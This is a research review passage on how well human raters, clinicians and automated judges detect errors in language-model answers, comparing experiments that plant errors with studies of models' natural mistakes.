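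Persuasive writing doesn't always affect people's judgment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made predictions from census and student data with the help of different kinds of explanation. The kind of explanation had no substantial effect on how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues examined a more specific danger, which is that a confident tone might stop people from noticing errors. They asked language models to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions about style. One told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked several kinds of error in the answers. The researchers marked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves,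 as an estimate of the true error rate. These are the shares of answers in which each group marked a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request:

| Instruction about tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers marked fewer. The crowd workers marked a little over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, and about a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The two groups may have objected to different answers, so these ratios are not detection rates.

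The crowd workers were supposed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they had little time. Checking two answers for seven kinds of error paid £0.60, and the median pay of over £13 an hour suggests that this usually took less than three minutes.

This experiment varied the tone of answers that contained natural errors, whereas an error-injection study would have planted the same mistake in answers with different tones. Each instruction produced a new answer with its own mistakes, so it changed the true error rate as well as how the errors sounded. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe, but its cautious version described how to make ordinary gin and suggested asking a friend. The errors in assertive answers may also have been harder to find for reasons unrelated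 to tone.

The researchers' own marks are also limited, because the researchers knew what they were testing and could recognise an assertive answer, which might have influenced how hard they looked for errors. Their percentages also come from small samples (6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones), so the increase across the three rows could be due to chance. The growing gap between the researchers and the crowd is more convincing. It widens from about 5 percentage points to 22, and the standard error of that change is roughly 8 points.

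The crowd marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple language and 4.4% of those written in technical language, but the difference was not significant. An assertive tone therefore seems to have affected the crowd's marks more than technical language did. Experimenters could test this properly by planting the same error in a cautious and an assertive version of one answer, keeping all the other claims the same, and comparing the detection rates.

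### Which errors lower the overall score

Hosking and colleagues also compared errors with overall scores in 900 answers whose tone they had not changed. One group of crowd workers checked the answers for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals. A different group rated the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they considered important. The researchers then used lasso regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the overall score when the others stayed the same.

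Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request also lowered it, but by much less. Four of the ten types, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no estimated effect. People may still have cared about these four, because each appeared in less than 1% of the answers and lasso regression tends to drop such rare features.

Factual errors may have had a small effect on overall scores because the people giving those scores missed them, rather than because they forgave them. Only the other group was told to check facts. Mistakes in the marking would shrink the estimated effect further. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, with scores of 0.64 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

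The workers who checked for errors also gave overall scores, and in almost every case these scores were more closely related to the errors they had marked. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for specific errors influences the overall rating. But the same person made both judgments, so a poor first impression could also have lowered the score and made the worker more inclined to mark errors.

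There is some evidence for this second explanation. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for an unrelated request. The instructions told workers to judge the facts regardless of the request, so the mismatch should not have affected their accuracy ratings. They still marked such answers as factually wrong more often.

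## Do expertise, sources, warnings or AI help raise the catch?

Expertise, sources, warnings and AI can each help, but how much depends on what the reader is trying to do. Professional writers who checked one clause at a time against its source judged 90% of the clauses correctly, while physicians who edited draft messages to patients left about two-thirds of the planted errors in place. Warnings and training have had modest effects. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a warning raised the penalty for minor fabrications by less than 0.2 points, and training helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers find about one more of nine major errors.

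### Using planted errors to choose raters

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) used planted errors to decide whom to hire to check summaries of science fiction stories. The summaries averaged 227 words and the stories about 5,200, so checking one statement could mean searching a long text. In the qualification test, candidates saw a highlighted clause from a summary and decided whether the story supported it. The researchers had altered half of the clauses by negating a statement or swapping one name or thing for another, then checked by hand that the story didn't support the altered versions.

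The researchers first tried crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, accepting only those with the site's "Master's" qualification and an approval rating of at least 90%. These workers judged 62% of the clauses correctly and agreed only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, recruited through Upwork, judged 90% correctly and had a kappa of 0.71.

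The gap is wider than it looks, because guessing would get half the clauses right. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, the crowd workers knew it for about 24% of the clauses and the writers for 80%. Adding more crowd workers is an expensive way to close the gap. If three people are each right 62% of the time, their majority vote is right only about 68% of the time. Matching one writer would take about 27 crowd workers, or more if they tended to make the same mistakes.

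The six freelancers whom Krishna and colleagues hired had degrees, mostly in English, creative writing or education, and had worked in jobs such as copywriting, editing and teaching. They didn't need to know anything about the subject, since the story contained all the evidence. Wu and Aji's experts, who marked down major errors far more than the crowd did, also had a good general education rather than knowledge of each topic. Both results suggest that close reading is a large part of expertise in these tasks, though motivation may matter too. Krishna and colleagues had interviewed the freelancers, who may have been keener to do well. Six of the nine freelancers who took the test reached the required score of 85%. If the 90% average covers only those six, it partly reflects the selection.

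A screening test for raters has to be long enough to separate good raters from lucky ones. On a test of 20 clauses with a pass mark of 17 (85%), someone who is right 62% of the time has about a 2% chance of passing, and someone who is right 90% of the time has about an 87% chance. With ten clauses and a pass mark of nine, the chances are about 6% and 74%, so the shorter test admits more weak raters and turns away more good ones. Once work has begun, researchers can also hide planted errors among the ordinary answers to check whether raters are still paying attention.

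Passing a hiring test with planted errors shows that a rater can spot a negation or a swapped name when they have the source and know they are looking for unsupported claims. It doesn't show that they would notice a missing fact, or a false claim in an answer that came without a source. People may also read more carefully during the test than they do after dozens of answers in routine work. If researchers keep only the people who pass, the detection rates they report will be little guide to how the rejected raters would have done.

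The format of the test probably helped the writers as well, because a highlighted clause shows a rater where to look. Someone reading a whole answer first has to suspect a particular claim. Krishna and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same summaries. When three people each rated a whole story summary on a 100-point scale, their scores had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points. When three people judged every clause and the researchers averaged the results, the standard deviation fell to 6.8 points. Some of that drop comes from averaging, which tends to cancel out careless judgments. The standard deviation also measures agreement, and raters can agree because they have all missed the same error.

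### Physicians who edit AI drafts

Biro and colleagues tested skilled readers whose main task was something other than finding errors. In their 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, 20 primary care physicians dealt with 18 simulated messages from patients, each accompanied by an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a planted error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

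- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from the PcMED Project, reports that 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in AI-drafted responses. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without edits.

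These figures also imply that some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in. At least 65% missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% must have read it closely enough to change something else.

Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these misses. Only five physicians flagged the reply about the child, whose symptoms Medical Economics describes as textbook signs of ketoacidosis. At least 13 physicians also missed the misspelt drug name, which required no diagnosis to spot.

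The researchers suggest that reliable help made the physicians less watchful. Fourteen of the 18 drafts contained no planted error, so a physician who trusted every draft would have been right most of the time. The researchers also suggest that a plausible draft makes it harder to think of another diagnosis. Without a draft, a physician has to work out what might be wrong with the child, but a physician who starts with a draft about stomach viruses may only consider whether it covers that diagnosis well.

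Editing also draws attention to things other than mistakes. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch, edited AI drafts of others, and for the rest told the model what to change. Much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations, which is useful but can be done well without asking whether the medical advice is right. Telling the model what to change took less effort than direct editing but introduced errors.

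In real use, clinicians can also reject a draft, which seems to filter out many of the bad ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), the drafts clinicians used had an average of 0.27 errors, against a comparison figure of 0.69. But a larger share of the errors in the used drafts involved subtle clinical reasoning, such as failing to refer a patient for urgent care or to say when the patient should seek help. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis in the simulation were errors of this kind. The lower average may exaggerate how well clinicians filter drafts, because they may be more willing to use drafts that answer simple questions, which probably contain fewer errors.

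The simulation by Biro and colleagues was small, with 20 physicians and four errors, and no real patient could come to harm. The researchers counted an error as missed if the physician didn't correct it, so someone who noticed the misspelt drug name but thought it harmless would count as having missed it. No group replied without drafts, so we can't tell how many physicians would have overlooked the blood clot anyway. Still, 90% of the participants said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use, so most were unaware of how much they had let through.

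### Full articles, passages and explanations

Evidence can make errors easier to catch. In *Catch Me if You Search*, search results nearly doubled the penalty for minor errors. But the form of the evidence matters a great deal. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three forms in an experiment with 162 Americans from Prolific. A language model had extracted five details from each of three news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study, the threats to the species and the main finding. All 15 answers were correct, so the researchers had the model write a plausible but incorrect version of each, which they edited to match the correct answer in format and detail. For example, one incorrect answer gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta.

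Participants marked each answer as right or wrong, and about 30% of the answers were incorrect. One group could open the full article, a second could read the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third could read a language model's explanation.

| Evidence | Average time | Judgments that were right | Answers accepted | Estimated detection rate | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
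| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

We can estimate the detection rates because we know the share of incorrect answers:

detection rate = 0.5 + (share of right judgments − share of answers accepted) / (2 × 0.3)

Someone who accepts every answer judges 70% of them correctly and has a detection rate of 0.

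People with an AI explanation were the fastest but missed about 60% of the incorrect answers. Irons and colleagues report that this group did significantly worse on incorrect answers than either of the other two. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because people who read an explanation also rejected very few correct answers. The estimated rates give a d′ between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The explanations seem mainly to have made people less willing to reject an answer.

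Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether a form of help is safe. If only 5% of the answers were incorrect and people behaved the same way, the group with explanations would be right about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the group with full articles, but would still miss 60% of the errors.

The experiment tested explanations under rather unfavourable conditions. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the incorrect ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had good reason to treat a one-sided defence as the result of a check. A model that had really checked the answers might have helped them more. Irons and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations recommended a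 decision, and suggest testing explanations that present evidence or argue both for and against the answer.

The breakdown by answer type is more relevant to long-form answers. For simple details, such as a location, the form of the evidence made no clear difference to accuracy. For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with explanations accepted far more answers than the other groups and were less accurate than people with the full article. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory. They also excluded articles for which participants rarely or never opened the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how often people at work would check it.

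Krishna and colleagues found that pointing raters to the right passages saved some time at the start but didn't help them catch more errors. They planted errors in 50 clauses, left another 50 unaltered, and adjusted the surrounding text so that it wouldn't contradict the planted errors. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly when they had the full story without highlights, which left little room for improvement, and 92% when the researchers had highlighted the relevant sentences by hand. Highlighting cut the median time per clause from 116 seconds to 60 for the first five clauses of a summary, but it made almost no difference over the whole task, probably because raters soon got to know the story. Almost all of the five raters who were asked about highlighting said they still needed to read the whole source.

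### Critiques written by AI

The explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues mostly defended the answer. A model can also write a critique, which lists possible flaws and so encourages people to look for them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early test of this with summaries, including some that people had written to mislead. When raters had a model's critiques, they found more flaws in every kind of summary, gave lower ratings, and took about the same amount of time.

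Minor criticisms increased the most, though raters also made more major and critical ones. By type, criticisms of coverage (something the summary had left out) increased the most, while criticisms of accuracy rose only modestly. This is encouraging because omissions are hard to notice without help. But raters edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques that they used, so the extra criticisms were largely the model's own. A critique can raise the false-alarm rate, just as a defence can lower the detection rate, so the lower ratings are an improvement only if the extra criticisms were justified.

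*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested critiques of computer code with planted bugs. CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to write critiques, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the bugs than human contractors did. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, so they were not careless. They were fairly experienced in Python but sometimes didn't know the subject the code dealt with.

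A person may add little to a model that catches more errors than they do. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Their own experiment used natural errors. They had people from Prolific check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and built an AI checker that searched the web and judged the same sentences. The average person was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote and 87.7% for the AI checker.

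People did better than the checker when its confidence was low. The checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority vote 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

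Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them the checker's verdict, confidence and explanation made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations worked better and raised overall accuracy by two points, to 91.3%. Because people judged only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, this implies a gain of about 14 points on those sentences. Irons and colleagues found the same pattern of reliance, even though one experiment used planted errors and the other natural ones. In both, people relied too much on the AI when it gave reasons for a verdict, but not when they saw only passages of evidence.

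As raters gained experience, however, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed people towards a verdict made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it. A physician could do the same by noting a likely diagnosis before opening the draft. This would use up some of the time the draft saves, but it would be easy to test with the four errors that Biro and colleagues used.

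### Automated judges

Developers could also leave the judging entirely to a model. Planted errors are a good way to test model judges too, but models have improved so quickly that older results are a poor guide to what they can do now.

In a 2024 study, Doddapaneni and colleagues tested five models on their set of 2,400 altered answers, and on average the models missed more than half of the drops in quality. When GPT-4 Turbo scored answers one at a time and explained its scores, it gave 54% of the answers with factual alterations the same score as the original. It did much better when it also had the correct answer for comparison, giving full marks to only 11% of the factually altered answers.

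A detailed scoring rubric seems to have made GPT-4 Turbo less likely to change a score for any reason, much as the AI explanations made people less likely to reject an answer. With the rubric, the share of factual alterations that left its score unchanged rose from 54% to 73%. In the same test, the share of harmless edits that changed its score fell from 29% to 4%.

Llama 3 70B, by contrast, was too strict. With the correct answer for comparison, it gave full marks to only 1% of the answers with factual alterations, but also to only 13% of those with harmless edits.

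In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers from a science forum on Reddit. They chose highly rated answers of 500 to 1,000 characters and had a model reverse a statement or replace a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". In one batch, only 57% to 58% of the altered answers passed a human check for plausibility and falsity, so this method needs a lot of checking. The final set contains 1,001 pairs.

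GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged 67% of the answers correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 60% when it compared the original and altered versions side by side. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real, fell from 0.67 to 0.53. This is surprising, because seeing both versions should make the altered text stand out. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, did improve with side-by-side comparison, from 65% to 71%. The best models tested were right only about 70% of the time on single answers, where guessing would give about 50%.

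Errors in reasoning are harder to catch because a judge can't find them by looking up a fact. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted circular arguments, unsupported claims and similar flaws in long research reports on ten questions, while keeping the writing fluent. An existing automated judge lowered its scores by about 9% on average and scored several of the flawed reports higher than the sound ones. *DREAM*'s own judge, which could search for evidence and followed a plan for testing each argument, lowered its scores by about 40%. The judges used different scales, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The higher scores for some flawed reports are stronger evidence that the existing judge was missing the flaws.

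The same paper shows that checking claims only against their cited sources can miss false claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues took 15 true claims with supporting citations and wrote a false counterpart for each, also with a matching citation. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with false ones. A method that only compared each claim with its cited source gave the same score throughout, while one that searched for outside evidence gave lower scores as the number of false claims rose. A human rater who checks only the citations could also miss the false claims.

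Newer models do much better. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tested six models on errors planted in scientific papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when given a single instruction to review the whole paper, and 71.6% with OpenAIReview, a system in which the model works through the paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. Claude Opus 4.7 found 68.1% with the same system, and the six models together found 83.3%. GPT-5.5 did best on flawed experiments (85% found) and false claims (83%), and worst on small changes to equations (47%).

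These figures probably understate what the best judges can do. The researchers manually checked 40 of the planted errors and considered 33 valid, two not errors, and five ambiguous. If those proportions held for the whole set, a reviewer that flagged every real error and nothing else would score between 83% and 95%. This is a rough estimate, because the check covered just ten errors of each type. The researchers also ran the models without their reasoning modes, and developers have released stronger models since.

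False alarms are harder to assess, because some comments on unaltered passages may identify real errors. Users of a public version of OpenAIReview liked 407 comments and disliked 283, and a language model classified about 39% of the disliked comments as false alarms. But users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, and people who vote may not be typical, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these numbers.

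The 71.6% is not directly comparable with the results for the *BMJ*'s reviewers, who reported at most about a third of the major errors. The papers and errors were different, and OpenAIReview goes through every passage, while a human reviewer may stop early. People and models also tend to comment on different things. When the researchers compared AI reviews of real conference papers with the official human reviews, the human reviewers wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other matters that concern the whole paper.

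## How do planted mistakes differ from the ones models make?

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians left about two-thirds of the planted errors in their draft replies. They might catch more or fewer of the natural errors they would face in a real clinic. Planted and natural errors tend to differ in at least six ways, most of which probably make planted errors easier to catch.

| Feature | Planted errors | Natural errors | Are planted errors easier or harder to catch? |
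|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Mostly false facts | Also missing information, bad references and accepted false premises | Easier |
| Place | Wherever the experimenter chooses, often in a central claim | More often in later, more obscure details | Easier |
| Plausibility | Varies with the method | Usually fluent, and likely enough for the model to have written them | Easier for simple swaps, harder for errors chosen to fool a checker |
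| Number in one answer | Often exactly one | Sometimes several, which may be connected | Harder |
| Frequency across answers | Commonly a third to two-thirds of answers | Usually lower, as far as the rater can tell | Easier |
| Fit with the surrounding text | The rest of the answer still describes the truth | The rest of the answer may agree with the error | Easier |

### What experts find wrong with real answers

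Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) built HaluQuestQA, a collection of 698 questions with two answers each. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and covered seven fields, from physics to law. One answer was the forum's most popular reply, and the other came from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Experts with a degree in the relevant field highlighted each faulty passage, explained what was wrong with it, and chose the answer they preferred.

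The experts marked about 1,800 passages, using five categories: false assumptions in the question, false statements, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful references (including examples and analogies as well as links). Human and GPT-4 answers both scored well for factual accuracy and relevance but poorly for completeness and references. Some of GPT-4's web links were wrong or invented.

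Most error-injection studies plant false statements, so they test raters on a kind of fault that was relatively uncommon in these answers. Missing information and false assumptions in the question can both be harder to notice than a false statement. In technology and economics, about 40% of the questions contained a false assumption. Someone asked, for example, how prisoners get so muscular on terrible food, and the expert objected that not every prison serves terrible food. An answer that accepts a false assumption can mislead the reader even if none of its facts have been altered.

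The experts could mark only what they noticed, so the collection probably undercounts subtle false statements. Whether a simple explanation is missing something is also partly a matter of opinion. The experts often disagreed about which answer was better. On the roughly 15% of questions used to check agreement, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) averaged 0.36 and was only 0.01 in physics.

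People find more errors when they have to correct an answer than when they only highlight them. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 150 model answers in Chinese from Mu-SHROOM, a collection in which annotators had already highlighted false passages. They asked 40 people to make the answers accurate while changing as little else as possible. Each person corrected 15 answers, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts, and spent about four minutes on each. Four different people corrected each answer.

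| Share of annotators who had to agree | Highlighting: tokens marked per answer | Rewriting: tokens deleted per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

A token is a small piece of text, such as a Chinese character. The rewriters removed more than the highlighters had marked and agreed far more about what was wrong. Part of the difference in the last row is because four rewriters can agree unanimously more easily than up to six highlighters. The rewriters also had better search tools. Still, the result suggests that highlighting may miss many natural errors.

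The choice between Google and GPT-4o made no significant difference. People with a background in computing deleted about a fifth less text than the others, most of whom had studied humanities. Liu and colleagues suggest that the others knew more about the history and art in many of the questions.

Some natural errors are obvious. One answer in Mu-SHROOM listed a Russian director's films and then broke down into phrases such as "18% White". Nearly every reader would notice that, although a few of the highlighters left it unmarked. Mu-SHROOM also selected answers that appeared to contain errors, so it can't show how often errors occur.

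### Longer answers contain more errors

Experimenters who plant an error usually try to keep the answer's length the same, but in real answers errors become more common as length increases. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at five lengths from 100 to 500 words. An automated checker split each answer into single claims and looked for support on Wikipedia, then on Google. The share of claims for which it found support, called factual precision, fell in the biographies from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the other descriptions, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

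Even these small declines can mean many more errors, because longer answers also contain more claims. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it has about 8.6 times as many false claims (5 × 9.5 / 5.5) and about 4.8 times as many true ones. If a rater prefers the longer biography, researchers who study only natural errors can't easily tell whether the rater was responding to the additional errors or the additional correct information.

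The automated checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims, so it may make mistakes about as often as GPT-4o does. Some of the decline could also come from true but obscure claims that the checker couldn't confirm. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages, but neither is certain.

Errors were more common after the first sentence of a biography. The checker found support for 97.1% of claims in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second, and 90.8% in all the sentences after the first. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this was because GPT-4o had already written a lot of text. They had it write a section on a person's early or personal life, varied the length of that section, and then measured precision in a 200-word section on the person's career. The length of the first section made almost no difference. But when GPT-4o wrote 400 words on one topic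 instead of 200 on each of two, precision fell by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. GPT-4o probably starts with well-known facts and becomes less reliable as it runs out of them.

The mistakes models make are harder to catch than planted ones because they tend to involve details that few readers know. An experimenter who plants mistakes in a correct answer can alter only facts that the answer got right, and these are probably better known on average.

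### One error or several

An answer with several errors gives the reader several chances to notice that something is wrong. If a rater notices each error with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the probability of noticing at least one of *n* errors is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

If a rater has a 30% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 30% in an answer with one error and 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in an answer with three. The rater is no better at spotting each error in the longer list and still misses an average of 2.1 out of three. The detection rate from a study that plants one error per answer may therefore understate how often people would recognise that a real answer with several errors is faulty, but it doesn't show whether they would find all the errors.

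The assumption of independence matters a lot. If 30% of raters know the subject and catch every error, while the other 70% catch none, the probability that a rater flags the answer is 30% however many errors it contains. Real raters probably fall between these extremes, since someone who knows too little about gene editing to spot one error is likely to miss the next.

Natural errors can also depend on each other. *OptArgus* (2026) tests ways of finding faults when language models turn practical problems into mathematical ones, using both injected errors and the models' own. The models' own work could contain several interacting faults, some better understood as consequences of an earlier mistake than as separate errors, so even counting them takes judgment.

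### The clues an edit can leave

An experimenter who changes one fact usually leaves the rest of the answer describing the truth. Take this invented answer about the Golden Gate Bridge:

> The bridge opened in 1937. Construction had started in 1933 and took a little over four years.

If the experimenter changes 1937 to 1947, the date no longer fits the second sentence, so even a reader who knows nothing about the bridge can tell that something is wrong. A model that had the date wrong from the start might instead have written that the bridge opened in 1947 after construction began in 1943. Both dates would be false but consistent with each other, so a reader would need outside knowledge to find the error.

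The rewriting experiment includes a mistake that a model made on its own. When asked about David Sandberg's first film as a director, the model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* and dated it to 1993. It added in a second sentence that the film won the Palme d'Or at Cannes and became a milestone in independent cinema. Steven Soderbergh directed that film, which came out in 1989. It did win the Palme d'Or, so the second sentence is true of the film but has nothing to do with Sandberg. A reader who looked up the prize would find that it was real and might trust the answer more. One rewriter replaced the film with *Lights Out* (2016) and deleted the second sentence.

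Models don't always carry an error through, however. Zhao and colleagues changed a fact in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, such as the subject's date of birth, and had the model continue from there. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% after the original opening, and in all the later sentences it was slightly higher than with the original. A false claim made the next one only slightly more likely to be false and had no clear effect on the claims after that. A wrong birth date affects few later statements, whereas naming the wrong film affects everything the answer goes on to say about it. If a model gives a false date and then correct ones, its answer may contradict itself in the same way as a carelessly edited one.

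Human readers often miss contradictions, as the students in the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues did, so a contradiction may help them spot a planted mistake less than one would expect. Automated judges may benefit more. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) notes that swapping names often produces unrealistic edits, which powerful language models can easily recognise as artificial. The paper used a language model to write more natural errors in several steps, and in a check of 50 passages, human annotators judged these better than errors written in a single step.

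The most plausible natural errors may be ones a model makes every time. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes transient errors, in which a model gives different false answers when asked repeatedly, from stubborn ones, in which it confidently gives the same false answer each time. Asking the model again can expose only transient errors.

Stubborn errors are a particular problem for side-by-side comparisons. If both answers come from the same model and contain the same false claim, a rater who notices it still has no reason to prefer either answer, so the comparison doesn't train the model to avoid the error. In an error-injection study, the original answer doesn't contain the planted error, so the rater always has a better option.

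### Direct comparisons of planted and natural errors

The clearest evidence that planted mistakes can differ from the ones models make comes from automatic detectors. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared artificial errors with those that models made when summarising news. They created some of the artificial errors with simple rules, such as swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or adding "not". For the others, they took the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, assuming it was more likely to have changed the meaning.

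The errors models made varied greatly with the kind of summary. In one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 60% of the errors introduced information that was not in the article. Of the longer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 14% contained errors, and most of these errors garbled something the article did contain, often by combining two statements. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. A rule that swaps one name for another would rarely produce that mistake.

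Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on the artificial errors and tested them on both kinds. In each test, guessing would give 50%.

| Test material | Accuracy of detectors trained on artificial errors |
|---|---|
| New artificial errors | Over 90% |
| Real errors in CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 64–77% |
| Real errors in BBC summaries | 51–54% |

Training on 2,000 BBC summaries in which people had marked the real errors raised the best detector's accuracy on other BBC summaries to 79%. But detectors trained this way reached no more than 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Artificial errors were therefore only part of the problem, since training on real errors from one kind of summary also prepared detectors poorly for another. These were automatic detectors from 2021, which can learn superficial patterns in their training material. Human raters don't train on thousands of swapped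 names, so their performance won't necessarily drop in the same way.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* found that human reviewers had more trouble catching bugs that contractors had inserted into code than bugs ChatGPT had made itself. The ChatGPT bugs came from answers that a rater had already given a low score, pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, but contractors who reviewed that code were less likely to cover all its serious problems.

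This doesn't mean that planted bugs are generally harder to find. The contractors who inserted them tried to make them subtle, and the researchers asked them to confirm that an automated critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The natural bugs included only those that a person had already caught, which alone would make them seem easy. Suppose half of a model's bugs are easy, with an 80% chance that a reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A reviewer would catch 50% of all the bugs. But if the researchers keep only the bugs that a first reviewer caught, 80% of those will be easy, and a second reviewer will catch 68% of the bugs they kept.

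Small models that the researchers trained to tell altered code from unaltered code struggled to do so, so the inserted bugs left no obvious trace. But *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* acknowledges that these bugs were quite different from the ones models make, and this affected CriticGPT, which learned mostly from inserted bugs. Relative to ordinary ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT without an added search step did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

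More recent work shows that detectors trained on planted errors can catch real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that a language model had inserted into peer reviews, then tested them on 1,161 real reviews from a 2024 machine learning conference, in which annotators had found 20 errors. The best detector caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the sound material. If we count by review, that is about 250 false alarms, or more than 12 for every real error.

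Planting the right types of error in the right proportions doesn't guarantee that models will respond to natural errors in the same way. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted mistakes in multiplication problems to teach models to correct themselves. The planted mistakes covered nearly all the types of error that the models made, and often matched them exactly, but the training failed. The experiment tested models correcting their own work, so it doesn't show how people would respond.

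### Raters who rarely meet an error

People may stay more alert when errors are common. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target in an image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

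The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, half of which showed cancer, and missed 12%.

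The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the usual explanation that people who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one. The radiologists' sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so they may also have searched more carefully in the session, although 100 cases are too few to be sure. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it.

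Dewis, Hout and colleagues ran an experiment with 60 people and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If the same is true of reading, raters may be prone to miss a false answer after a long run of correct ones.

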